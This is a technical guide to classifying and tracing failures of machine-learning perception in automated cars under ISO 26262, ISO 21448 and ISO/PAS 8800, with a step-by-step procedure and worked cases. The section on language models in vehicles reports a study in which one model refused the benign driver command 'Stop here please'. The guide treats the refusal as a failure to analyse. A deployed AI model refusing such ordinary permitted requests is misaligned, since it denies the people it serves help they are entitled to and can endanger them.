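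Only the selection of images the car encounters remains random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) models a learned sign detector's probability of failure as the long-run share of wrong responses to randomly drawn images. A miss then looks like a random failure, although the paper describes the detector as deterministic and systematic. In the paper's worst case, the detector gives a wrong response to every image in a sequence, as happens when a car approaches a single snowy sign. The brightening bug also appears with some frequency on real roads, but nobody classes it as a random hardware fault on that basis.

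### From systematic failure to systematic fault

A systematic failure need not come from a systematic fault. IEC 61508 requires only that the failure have a cause, while IEC 61511, the corresponding standard for the process industry, requires a "pre-existing fault". The consultancy post *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures* calls this difference slight but critical. The missed sign is a systematic failure under IEC 61508 whatever its cause is called, but classifying it under IEC 61511 requires first deciding whether a gap in the training data is a fault.

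The word "fault" doesn't have a fixed meaning either. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns of this and adopts the vocabulary of ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a standard of software terms. In that standard, an error can be a human action, and a fault is the form the error takes in the software. Avižienis and colleagues use the opposite order, in which a fault leads to an error. By the standard's definitions, an engineer who forgets to collect snowy images makes an error, and the weak model could be the resulting fault.

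*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), a survey, infers that all faults of a medical machine-learning system would be systematic, because IEC 61508 generally assumes that software faults are. It likens biased datasets and fragile models to software bugs, since both come from an imperfect design process, but it acknowledges that the standard is not explicit about machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives some support to both views. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the introduction calls a model "incorrect" if its training data misses important cases, which is how engineers talk about faults. But Clause 9 lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verification, and without a specification it is hard to say what "incorrect" means.

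ISO/PAS 8800, as Mickle and Nelson present it in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar for engineers, does not settle whether a functional insufficiency is a kind of systematic fault. According to their slides, a functional insufficiency is a "systematic safety-related error" of an AI model, caused by its data, design or requirements, which suggests that it is. However, the same slides define AI safety in terms of AI errors caused by "faults and functional insufficiencies", which treats the two as separate causes. The word "systematic" also describes the error and not its cause, so the phrase is compatible with either view.

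ISO's introduction and scope support treating performance insufficiencies as separate from systematic faults, because both name insufficiencies apart from malfunctions or systematic errors. In slides on the planned document, Simkin (2021) gave the scope as functional insufficiencies, "classic systematic faults" and random hardware faults. "Classic" allows for a newer kind of systematic fault, but the word is not in the published scope. A safety argument that relies on the phrase "systematic safety-related error" should cite, rather than a webinar, clause 3.4 of ISO/PAS 8800, which contains the definitions of causes, errors and failures.

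### Reasons for two classes

A fault is a departure from a specification, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing automated driving, uses such departures to define what ISO 26262 covers. The brightening code departs from its specification because it returns 14 instead of the required 255. No comparable rule covers each image of a snowy sign. The 95% in SR1 is an overall rate, so a detector can reach it while missing every snowy sign.

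SR1 is also a specification, and a detector scoring 93%, taken as a whole, departs from it. But the detector misses 7% of frames where 5% would be acceptable, and nobody can say which misses make up the extra 2%.

The 5% allowance is a reason to separate performance insufficiencies from systematic faults. The team releases the detector expecting it to miss some frames, and designs the rest of the car accordingly. Software is also sold with undiscovered bugs, but no specification allows the brightening code to get a certain share of pixels wrong. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarises a failure in ISO 26262 as involving an abnormal condition, but a miss within the allowance is normal.

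Finally, a performance insufficiency may have no single defect to remove. A programmer can correct the brightening code with a one-line change, whereas retraining changes many weights at once. The new model may find snowy signs but miss signs in fog that the old model found.

None of these reasons applies when an ordinary bug caused the model's weakness. For example, two detectors might miss exactly the same snowy signs, one because its team had no snowy training images and the other because a script mislabeled the many snowy images its team had. The second team has a systematic fault in its training process, which somebody can find and correct. The classification therefore has to depend on the cause of the weakness.

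The more requirements a team writes, the more of its insufficiencies will be traceable to a fault. Suppose a written requirement calls for 500 images of snow-covered signs and the team collects 50. The shortfall can reasonably be called a fault in the process. Without the requirement, the same 50 images would have been evidence of an insufficiency. Salay and colleagues were already counting flaws in the training set as faults in 2017, before ISO/PAS 8800 called for teams to write requirements for their datasets.

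The most defensible reading is that a performance insufficiency causes systematic failures but is not itself a systematic fault. If someone broke a written rule for the code, data or process, that breach is a fault and may be the root cause of the insufficiency.

### Objections to a sharp line

#### The open environment

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that engineers separate "AI-related" from "non-AI-related" problems too strictly. They are responding to Koopman's remark that machine learning "breaks the Vee", meaning the V model of development. They think the open environment causes much of the difficulty, because developers cannot foresee every situation on public roads, however they build the car.

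The example of the snowy sign partly supports them. A hand-written program that looks for red octagons would also miss a half-covered sign if nobody had thought to require that it handle snow, so the missing requirement has nothing to do with machine learning.

Nolte and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the car's behaviour. In their hypothetical example, an automated car is passing a row of parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out between two of them. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, and the hazardous behaviour is staying in the lane at a speed too high to brake in time. The development team can establish both before it knows whether the cause would be a hardware failure, a sensor limit, a weak model or a missing requirement.

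The analysis of causes comes only after this. In the example, the specification omitted hidden areas that could contain pedestrians, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. If the car uses machine learning, the finding becomes a requirement that the training set contain labelled hidden areas.

The example shows how to handle a specification insufficiency, which is the easier case for their argument. It doesn't cover a model that is trained on the labelled areas and still fails to predict the pedestrian. Nolte and colleagues accept that AI components have specific risks from performance insufficiencies. They also count a dataset's class labels, distribution and coverage as specific to AI. Their objection concerns the distinction between AI and other technology. It doesn't undermine the distinction between faults and insufficiencies, which also applies without AI. For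 example, a camera with too little resolution has a performance insufficiency.

#### A wider definition of safety

Koopman and Widen question the definitions that both classes depend on. Unlike ISO 26262, ISO 21448 does not assume that the intended design is safe, but it does assume that developers can make the specification complete enough before release. This may be impossible if many of the remaining hazards are each very rare.

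In one of Koopman and Widen's examples, a manufacturer programmed a driving automation system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which broke traffic law and led to a recall. The software did what its designers intended, so it had no fault in the ordinary sense, and no technical limit kept it from stopping. Koopman and Widen expect that people would still see an unreasonable risk in automated law-breaking even if a study found that rolling stops reduced rear-end collisions.

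They propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints, as shown by a safety case. The constraints include limits on risk, legal and ethical rules, and limits on patterns of harm, such as a concentration of accidents in one neighbourhood. A loss can be an injury or damage to property or the environment. They also remove the phrase that limits a safety case to a given environment, so the safety case must cover what happens when the car leaves its intended conditions.

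In the snowy sign example, this closes the loophole in Burton's contract, which a detector can satisfy if its assumptions leave out snow. Under the wider definition, the car must recognise that it has left its intended conditions and respond acceptably, unless the safety case assigns that task to a human. But an engineer can't tell from the definition whether to correct code or collect images, and somebody still has to write the constraints. Koopman and Widen themselves allow ISO 26262 to keep narrower terms, as long as those terms don't stop design teams from using the wider ones.

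#### Components rated QM

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, object that engineers sometimes misuse the classification by assuming that a component rated QM under ISO 26262, and therefore without an ASIL, needs no further safety analysis.

Their example is a function that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. On a similar road close to a motorway, the perception software places the car on the motorway and the function offers to take over. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The ISO 26262 analysis combines three ratings:

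| Factor | Rating | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | S2 | Severe injuries, survival probable |
| Exposure | E2 | Low probability of the situation |
| Controllability | C2 | Normally controllable |

Together these give a rating of QM. Severity and controllability are the same under ISO 21448, but that standard requires an assessment of the residual risk for any hazard with both values above zero, even when exposure is low.

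Abbaspour and colleagues assume in their example that the residual risk is too high. The example therefore shows that the risk has to be assessed, not that the function was dangerous. The QM rating is also questionable, because a controllability rating of C3 would have produced ASIL A, and a driver may not regain control easily just after the car has signalled that they can let go of the wheel. Part of the problem could therefore lie in the ISO 26262 analysis itself.

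The argument supports analysing systematic faults and performance insufficiencies separately. Suppose the stop-sign detector only shows signs on the dashboard and is rated QM because the driver is watching the road. A team that treated the detector's weakness in snow as just another systematic fault might stop at that rating. A separate analysis of insufficiencies would consider a driver who has come to rely on the display.

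### Language models in vehicles

The stop-sign detector has a clear task, but in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined a case where the task is vague. They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a speech recogniser transcribes the driver's words, a language model chooses a script, and the car executes it. They spoke 30 commands to each of four language models, ten each for highways, junctions and parking.

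When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help, while the other three models chose to stop. The refusal doesn't easily fit the definition of a systematic failure. A language model often picks its words partly by chance, so the same command may get a different reply next time, even with frozen weights. The carmaker also can't correct the training, because another company trained the model for general use. That company may have wanted cautious refusals, which suit a chat assistant better than a moving car.

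There is also little to compare the outputs with. Feakins and colleagues used keyword rules as a baseline, and the models agreed with it on 57% to 70% of commands, but they stress that the baseline is not the correct answer. For example, the baseline and all four models responded to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane, which may surprise a driver who only wanted to go faster. For "Slow down and move to the right lane", the baseline only changed lane and GPT-5.2 only adjusted the speed.

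Other problems in the same test are easier to classify. In one run the speech recogniser returned empty text, and Claude Opus 4.5 still chose a lane change to the left. A conventional check for empty input would have prevented this. If the specification required such a check, its absence is a systematic fault; otherwise, the specification is insufficient.

Delay is similar, because a time limit is easy to write down. The fastest model took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres in that time. The slowest response took 105 seconds. The timings are dated because newer models have replaced all four. Testing 30 commands can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs.

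Feakins and colleagues assign delay to ISO 21448 and the refusal to value alignment under ISO/PAS 8800. ISO uses "value alignment" to mean that the system's behaviour fits human values and what people expect the system to do. Its few short sections on the subject suggest, among other things, specifying the values, which for a language model usually means writing instructions in plain language. Following a seemingly good instruction such as "Always obey a command to stop" could be dangerous when the car is on a railway crossing.

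The behaviour-first approach of Nolte and colleagues works best here. A team can require the car to reach a safe stop within a set time after a stop command, whatever the language model returns. Koopman and Widen would call this requirement a safety constraint. The team can then test the whole car against it without first deciding whether the model's refusal is a fault. A QM rating for a voice assistant would not settle that question either, once the assistant can steer the car.

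### What depends on the answer

How a team must handle the remaining errors depends on whether the weakness is classed as a fault or an insufficiency. If every miss resulted from a fault, a team that knew of misses would have to remove their cause, and SR1's 5% allowance would make no sense. If the weakness is an insufficiency, the team may release the detector once it has shown that the residual risk meets the acceptance criterion.

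The classification also determines what a supplier's certification covers. A supplier who certifies that a detector is "free of systematic faults" may mean only the code, while the carmaker believes the certification includes the weights. The contract and the safety argument should therefore define "systematic fault" and state whether it includes gaps in the training data. IEC 61508 has no separate class for performance insufficiencies, and the usual measures against systematic failures would leave the model largely unexamined, so a safety argument under that standard should also list the extra measures the team applied to the model.

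Classifying a performance insufficiency as a systematic fault changes neither the hazard nor the repair for a known cause. A car that runs a stop sign endangers the same people whether the cause was an overflow or a gap in the training data, and the vehicle-level safety goal is the same. If a detector fails because its training data lacked snowy images, engineers need to add them under either classification.

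## How to classify an observed failure

Suppose the car has failed to stop at a stop sign, and its engineers have a recording of the raw camera frames and the detector's output. They have to classify the failure as a random hardware fault, a systematic fault, a specification insufficiency or a performance insufficiency. The procedure has six steps, and the table shows how far each of the first five narrows the choice. Restarting the car's computer or installing an update can erase the evidence of a hardware fault, so both should wait until step 2 is complete.

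| Step | Result | Rules out | Leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Requirement | The output met the requirement, but the car was in danger | An adequate requirement | Whether the detector could meet a better one |
| | The output breached the requirement | Nothing yet | All four classes |
| 2. Replay | The error repeats on a second car | A hardware fault confined to the first car | Systematic fault, either insufficiency |
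| | The error repeats only on the first car | A cause that every car shares | Damaged hardware, or a wrong file or setting in that car |
| | The error does not repeat | A cause that depends on the image alone | Brief hardware fault, or software that depends on timing or load |
| 3. Reference | The reference finds the sign | Weak trained weights as the only cause | Errors in the deployed code, damaged memory, precision lost in conversion |
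| | The reference misses it too | A deployment error as the only cause | Weak model, training fault, or a mistake that both versions share |
| 4. Design | Correcting a departure from the design removes the error | An insufficiency as the only cause | How the departure got through review |
| | The engineers find no departure | The faults they checked for | Other faults, either insufficiency |
| 5. Input space | The situation is inside | A missing requirement to handle it | Performance insufficiency |
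| | The situation is outside, or nobody addressed it | A breach of the model's specification | Specification insufficiency, misuse |

### Step 1: Compare the output with the requirement, and the requirement with what safety needs

ISO 26262, as quoted in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, defines an error as a discrepancy from the "true, specified or theoretically correct" value. The true and specified values can differ. If a requirement would have allowed the accident, it is insufficient, regardless of the results of later steps.

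A person can establish the ground truth for a detector by looking at the image. Software that predicts what a pedestrian will do next, or plans the car's path, has no such ground truth. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) therefore judged automated cars against traffic rules and human intuition as well as ground truth.

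The engineers need the frames from the whole approach to the sign, because SR1 allows a few missed frames. *STEAM & MoSAFE* recommends specifying harmful patterns of misses directly, for example as the total time an object goes undetected.

### Step 2: Replay the recorded input on the deployed system

The engineers replay the raw frames on the same computer, then on a second car with the same software, to see whether the failure repeats. The frames should come from before the preprocessing stage, or the replay will skip the code that brightens them. Any camera error is already in the recording and will repeat on every car, so the engineers should check the images before the replay.

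An error that disappears on replay may come from timing or load rather than a hardware fault. When Fu and colleagues ran driving software in a simulator, an overloaded graphics processor could drop a video frame, and the software then missed objects. A replay on an idle computer would not reproduce this error, so engineers should also replay the input under the original timing and load.

The outputs may also differ slightly between runs. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that the result of adding rounded numbers depends on the order of the additions, which can vary when a chip does many at once. If a sign's detection score is very close to the threshold, the detector may report the sign in one run and miss it in the next. The cause is then the model's thin margin, not a fault in the chip.

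### Step 3: Run a reference implementation and compare the outputs within a tolerance

A reference implementation is a simpler version of the software that the engineers have more reason to trust. It is usually the trained model, run at full numerical precision with the preprocessing used in training.

*ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) is a tool for making this comparison on mobile phones. It records every layer's output, replays the same data through the reference, and measures the difference at each layer relative to the range of that layer's values. A difference at the model's input points to the preprocessing. A small drift across the layers suggests rounding, while a sudden jump suggests that one operation is wrong. In one image classifier with 8-bit numbers, the difference stayed below 10% with simple, slow routines but jumped at the second layer with optimised ones,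 because the optimised routine for that layer had a bug.

The engineers also need to decide how large a difference matters. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, derive the tolerance from the trained model's spare performance. Let ε be the largest difference between the outputs of the trained and deployed models. For the mean absolute error, the average size of the model's mistakes:

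error of deployed model ≤ error of trained model + ε

One of their models estimates a helicopter's weight. Its mean error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so the tolerance ε could be at most 0.017. Another performance measure had a smaller margin, which reduced ε to 0.008. Over 4,288 samples, a version with 16-bit floating-point numbers differed from the trained model by at most 0.003 and passed. A version with 12-bit integers differed by up to 0.02 and failed.

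For detectors, Valot and colleagues move the corners of each predicted box by ε in whichever direction reduces its overlap with the true box, then recompute the precision score. The tolerance is the largest ε that keeps this score above its minimum, which is 0.90 for the stop-sign detector. Moving corners cannot represent a detection that disappears, so the detection scores need a tolerance too.

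### Step 4: Check the code, conversion and configuration against the design

Even when the reference and the deployed software agree, the engineers should check for mistakes that the two may share. They check the colour order, size, brightness scale and orientation of the images, the weights file, and the settings of the tool that converted the model for the car. They also check the training code and the labels.

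Such mistakes are common. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) collected 304 real examples from two websites used by programmers. Many such mistakes produce no error message and only make the model look weak. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a detector that finds people in aerial video. After conversion to 8-bit numbers, the detector scored 0.694 with a suitable setting for choosing the number range but 0.361 with the software library's default, even though the weights were identical.

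When the engineers find a departure from the design, they correct it and replay the recording. If the detector still misses the sign, there is another cause. This could easily happen in the snowy-morning example, because the sign is still half covered after they correct the brightening code.

### Step 5: Check whether the situation lies in the specified input space

Checking whether a failure occurred within the specified operating conditions is easiest when the specification contains numbers. Conrad and Schildbach specify a path planner for use on German motorways at air temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, with winds below about 74 km/h, road friction between 0.15 and 1.2, and no pedestrians or bicycles. An engineer can compare a recording of the failure with each limit.

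The comparison covers only what is on the list. On a gritted motorway at −5 °C in a light wind, every listed value may be within its limits while snow covers the signs. The engineer should record such a situation as "not addressed", because calling it "inside" would wrongly suggest that somebody had considered it.

### Step 6: Assign the class and record the confidence

Confidence in the classification is high if the engineers can make the error come and go by changing one thing, such as the order of the colour channels. It is moderate if they have only ruled out the alternatives, and low if they could not reproduce the error or have no raw recording. They should be able to classify an error as "undetermined".

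The record should list the software versions, the tolerance and the checks that nobody made. It should also have separate fields for the weakness in the running system and its root cause, since the two can belong to different classes.

### Four cases with a clear answer

#### Swapped colour channels

The model takes colour channels in the order red, green, blue, but the deployed code supplies them as blue, green, red, so the red sign is blue in the model's input. Every car misses the sign, but the reference detects it. The first difference between them appears at the model's input, and swapping the channels back removes it. The failure can therefore be classified as a systematic fault with high confidence.

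An overall test might not have caught the swapped colour channels. Qiu and colleagues found that swapping channels reduced image classifiers' accuracy by 7–19%, but reduced object detectors' mean average precision by at most 4%. A stop-sign detector that scored 0.95 could lose that much and still pass the 0.90 test. Its loss could be larger, though, because detecting signs may depend more on colour than detecting the everyday objects in their data.

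#### A flipped bit in weight memory

In a common 8-bit format, the number 3 is 00000011, and flipping the first bit turns it into −125. Suppose this happens in one car to a weight that its model needs to detect stop signs. The car then misses a stop sign every time the same scene is replayed, until a restart reloads the weights from storage. A second car running the same model detects the sign.

If the weights in a car's memory differ from those in the released file, the failure can be classified with high confidence as a random hardware fault. If the computer was restarted before the comparison, the error is gone, and a software timing bug would explain the remaining evidence equally well. If the released file itself contains the wrong weight, every car has it, and the failure comes from a systematic fault in the release process.

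#### Snow-covered signs absent from the training data

Every car misses the sign in the snow, the reference misses it too, and the engineers find no departure from the design. The detector finds the same sign in a photograph taken after the snow has melted. This is a performance insufficiency, and if the requirements don't cover snow, there is also a specification insufficiency.

The engineers should first check whether the snow was on the sign or the camera lens. Snow on the lens stays in the same part of the image as the car moves, whereas snow on a sign grows with the sign as the car approaches. The engineers can be confident about how to classify the failure before they know why the model is weak, which takes further experiments to find out.

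#### A hand-held sign absent from the requirements

A worker at a roadworks site holds up a stop sign, and the detector reports nothing. This output meets the requirements, which define a stop sign as fixed to a post. But the car still has to stop, so under step 1 the failure is a specification insufficiency.

The case may also involve a performance insufficiency. After the team adds the requirement, a model trained only on fixed signs may still fail to meet it. The team should record this as unknown until someone tests the model.

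### Two contested cases

#### A labelling script that shifted the training boxes

A script moved every box in the training data 10 pixels to the right, and the model learned to predict boxes with the same shift. For a nearby sign 100 pixels wide, the predicted and true boxes share 90 pixels of a combined width of 110, an overlap of 82%. For a distant sign 20 pixels wide, they share 10 pixels of 30, or 33%. Detection tests commonly require an overlap of at least 50%, so the model appears to be weak on distant signs.

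The error repeats on every car. The reference gives the same output as the deployed model because both use the same weights, and distant signs are inside the input space. Unless step 4 includes the training code, the procedure classifies the failure as a "performance insufficiency". The test score may also look good if the same script prepared the test labels, because the shifted predictions then match the shifted labels. Testing on images that people labelled independently would reveal the problem.

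If the team classifies the case as a systematic fault, it has to correct the script, find every dataset the script processed and every model trained on those datasets, and ask why nobody noticed. If it classifies the case only as a performance insufficiency, it may release the detector without correcting the script, and the script would then damage the next dataset.

Existing lists of defects do not settle how to classify such a failure. *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023) lists both wrong training scripts and poor training data among the root causes of defects, which would make the missing snow images a defect too. The most useful record includes both the model's performance insufficiency and its root cause, a systematic fault in the training process.

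#### Compression to 8-bit weights that loses small signs

To save memory and time, the team converts the trained weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. The conversion divides the range between the smallest and largest weight into 255 equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest of the resulting 256 values. The 8-bit model in the car misses a distant stop sign that the 32-bit model detects.

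Some loss of precision is normal when a detector is quantized. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) found that one common 8-bit conversion reduced the precision of a family of detectors by about 3–7% on clean images. For aerial images, *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026) reports that the drop was largest for small objects, and that retraining recovered less of the loss for them than for larger ones.

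The lost sign can count as a systematic fault if the design required the deployed model to match the trained one within a tolerance and it does not. The team then has to correct the conversion before release, even if the detector as a whole meets SR1. The lost sign can also count as a performance insufficiency, because the team chose 8 bits deliberately and the conversion worked as intended. The team then has to judge whether the 8-bit model finds enough distant signs, and may accept the loss if the residual risk is low enough.

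To classify the failure, the engineers can repeat the conversion with a different setting for the number range and, separately, run the 8-bit weights with simple reference routines. If the sign reappears in either experiment, they should look for a configuration error or a bug. *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) reports a chip that ignored the number ranges supplied with a model. Accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005, but the model compiled and ran without an error message. If the sign stays missing in both experiments and nobody wrote down a tolerance, the failure is better described as a performance insufficiency whose root cause is a design choice.

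*CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a more extreme failure that is instead a systematic fault. An 8-bit detector returned no detections because box coordinates and detection scores shared one number range. If the coordinates run up to 640, each step is about 2.5, and every score between 0 and 1 rounds to zero. No choice of setting could fix this. The conversion tool worked as instructed, but the fault is in the design, which gives the same useless result for every image.

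### The same ambiguity in sensors

The same problem arises with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), even without any machine learning. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts these sensors' problems into five categories by root cause and relates each to the standards.

| Category | Example | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
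| Hardware | Dead pixels | Mainly ISO 26262 |
| Software | Crash of the sensor's built-in software | Mainly ISO 26262 |
| Calibration | Camera knocked out of alignment | Mainly ISO 26262 |
| Environmental | Fog, or snow on the lens | ISO 21448 |
| Synergistic | Cracked lens that lets in moisture | Between the two |

Possenti and colleagues call all five categories "faults" and state that they use the word more broadly than ISO does. A reader who takes the label literally would class fog as a fault.

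The cracked lens shows why some cases don't fit neatly under one standard. The crack is a hardware fault, but the worst distortion appears only when moisture condenses in it, much as a triggering condition activates an insufficiency. Under the root-cause rule, the failure counts as a hardware fault because an intact lens would have kept the moisture out.

According to Possenti and colleagues, calibration that drifts with age may fall under either standard. One way to decide is to look for a written limit. If the design allows a camera to turn by half a degree over its life and it turns by two degrees, the mounting has malfunctioned. If the designers assumed that the camera would never move, the specification is insufficient. How to classify the 8-bit weights also depends on whether somebody had set a tolerance.

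The team also released software with 94 routines that add known sensor problems to recorded data and label each affected frame. Engineers could use it to practice the classification procedure on cases with known answers. The routines only imitate symptoms, and nobody has yet calibrated their severity against damaged sensors, so engineers who classify these cases correctly may still misclassify a real failure.

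### What happens when a study mixes the classes

In California, companies that test automated cars report disengagements, the occasions when automated driving stops and a human takes over. Fu and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis that linked most reported disengagements to machine-learning-based perception and control without clearly separating faults from insufficiencies. A manager could not tell from that analysis whether to assign people to debugging or to collecting data.

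They therefore classified more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 themselves, and found that insufficiencies had caused five times as many as faults had. However, they counted a fault only where a report clearly claimed one. A company that had not yet found its brightening bug would have reported only a missed stop sign, which looks like an insufficiency. If the count were 500 insufficiencies to 100 faults, and undiscovered bugs had caused 100 of the 500, the true ratio would be 400 to 200, or two to one.

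Fu and colleagues also watched 32 videos of road tests, just over ten hours in total, and found 71 situations with a wrong output. They attributed these to performance insufficiencies because the cars displayed no fault warning. The lack of a warning is weak evidence, since a fault such as swapped colour channels produces no warning either.

The 16 types of wrong output compiled from both sources include a missed object, a ghost object and a misread traffic sign. The list is useful for step 1, but it describes symptoms rather than causes. A missed object, for example, can come from a bug, a broken chip or a weak model.

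### Common mistakes

Only a departure from the design shows that somebody built something wrongly. Reproducing an error is weak evidence of this, because a model with frozen weights repeats its errors even when it was built as designed. Engineers used to conventional software may overlook this and treat every repeatable error as a bug.

People who train models often make the opposite mistake and treat every model error as an unavoidable limit. They may then spend months collecting images when the detector needs only one setting changed, as the detector for people in aerial video did.

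Two versions of a model can also have the same accuracy but behave differently on individual images. Shin ran one 8-bit image classifier on several processors. Where two processors used different routines for integer arithmetic, they agreed on only 958 to 965 of 1,000 images, yet overall accuracy stayed the same because the gains and losses cancelled out. With the full-precision version, they agreed on all 1,000. A detector that missed a sign in the car may therefore find it when an engineer replays the image on an office computer, although neither machine is broken. The engineer has to run the replay on the car's own type of processor and compare the results image by image.

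Finally, the weather is a poor guide to a failure's class, because snow can expose a bug as easily as a weak model. An engineer who classifies every winter failure under ISO 21448 will eventually send a team to photograph signs for a failure that required a code fix.

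## How to trace a failure to its root cause, and why it is hard

Engineers can establish that a stop-sign detector performs poorly on snow-covered signs without knowing why, and the right fix depends on the cause. For instance, adding pictures of snowy signs will not help if the training program skips the folder that holds them.

To find the root cause, the engineers work backwards from the car's behaviour to the detector's errors, from the errors to a weakness in the model, and from the weakness to whatever caused it during development. Recordings and test images are often enough for the early steps. The last step usually requires retraining the model, and even then the root cause can remain uncertain.

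### The chain from cause to harm

In Burton's causal model, a limitation in the training data or the architecture leads to an insufficiency, then to a wrong output, and then to a failure if later processing does not compensate. Engineers may therefore have to find two causes. For example, if the car checks the detector's output against a map of stop signs, they have to explain both why the model missed the sign and why the map did not contain it.

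Burton recommends analysing the chain in both directions. Working forwards, a team lists possible weaknesses and asks what each could lead to. Working backwards, it starts from a failure that occurred in testing. Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector includes these entries:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | The network is sensitive to minor changes in the image |
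| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | The specification is incomplete, and people can check only part of the model's behaviour |
| False detection | Reliance on a misleading cue | The training data contain accidental correlations |
| False detection | Lack of generalisation | Conditions on the road differ from the training data |

Each error appears with two different insufficiencies, and one insufficiency, lack of generalisation, appears with both errors and with two different causes. An engineer can therefore infer little about the cause from a missed detection alone.

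### Where insufficiencies come from

Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) groups the sources of insufficiency under three headings, which roughly match the places where ISO/PAS 8800 locates root causes: requirements, datasets and design.

- **Input space and task.** Roads are too varied for anyone to describe completely, and the task itself can be vague. It may be unclear, for example, whether a sign still counts when snow covers all of it. The result is what Burton and Herd call a semantic gap, a difference between what people intend and what the specification states.
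- **Data.** The images may be incomplete or inaccurate. People make mistakes when they label images by hand, and the mistakes may fall mostly on one class of object. Automatic scaling, which brings images from several sources into a common format, can introduce further problems.
- **Model.** A model that is too simple for its task ignores patterns that matter, while one that is too complex can learn irrelevant noise in the training images.

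Burton and Herd leave systematic faults and random hardware faults to a separate argument, so their headings are not a complete checklist for investigating a failure. An engineer who relied on them alone could find plenty of snowy images in the dataset, conclude that the data were adequate, and blame the model's architecture without checking whether the training program had read those images.

### From the car's behaviour to the errors that mattered

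A recording of a failure usually contains many errors, most of which may have had no effect. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) offers a way to find the ones that could have caused harm. It refines the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448 by considering sequences of errors over time. For example, a single missed detection may interrupt braking briefly, but the car can make up for it by braking harder afterwards.

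In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's worked example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. If it braked gently, at 1 m/s², it would stop five metres short. They then interrupt the braking in a mathematical model, let the car speed up again, and calculate how bad the outcome could be if the car can brake at up to 8 m/s².

| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Severity class |
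| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The severity classes come from ISO 26262 and range from no injuries (S0) to life-threatening or fatal injuries (S3). The effect of an interruption depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts. In one run, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same effect. That moment comes late in the approach, when the car has slowed to a few metres per second and has little room left.

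Suppose a car hits a stationary vehicle under these conditions, and the recording shows that missed detections interrupted the braking for 1.2 seconds in total. The missed detections alone cannot explain the collision, so the engineers should look elsewhere, for example at the brakes. If the interruptions totaled 3 seconds, the missed detections could explain the collision, but they might not fully explain it, because the table gives only the worst case for each duration.

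Czarnecki and Kuwajima also sort the conditions in a scene by whether they affect the system's input and whether they affect the chance of harm. An obstacle in the lane affects both. Its colour affects the camera image but not the consequences of hitting it. Road friction affects the stopping distance but, in their example, not the image. Only a condition that affects the input can be a triggering condition. An engineer investigating why the detector missed a sign can therefore ignore worn tyres, even if the car would have stopped in time with new ones.

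### From the errors to a weakness in the model

One missed sign does not show what the detector is weak at. A sign half covered in snow may also have been small and in shade, and any of these could have contributed to the miss. Engineers therefore look for a group of similar images on which the error rate is unusually high.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) automates this search. Safety experts first list the properties that matter, such as clothing colour or how much of a person is hidden. CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, labels each object in the test images with these properties. A search program then looks for groups of objects that share one or two properties and have high error rates, and ranks the groups by error rate and size.

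CLIP makes mistakes, which can hide a weakness by mixing other images into the weak group. The researchers checked 60 images by hand for each property to estimate how often CLIP was right, and then corrected the error rates. An invented example shows how the correction works. Suppose 70% of the signs that CLIP labels "snowy" are snowy, and 98% of those it labels "clear" are clear. The detector misses 45% of the signs in the "snowy" group and 6% in the "clear" group. Let x be its miss rate on signs that really are snowy and y its miss rate on signs that really are clear:

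0.70x + 0.30y = 0.45

0.02x + 0.98y = 0.06

The solution is x ≈ 0.62, so the detector misses about 62% of snowy signs, not 45%. The equations assume that the detector's misses do not depend on CLIP's mistakes. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption does not always hold, and it may well be false for snow, since a sign that the detector misses is probably also hard for CLIP.

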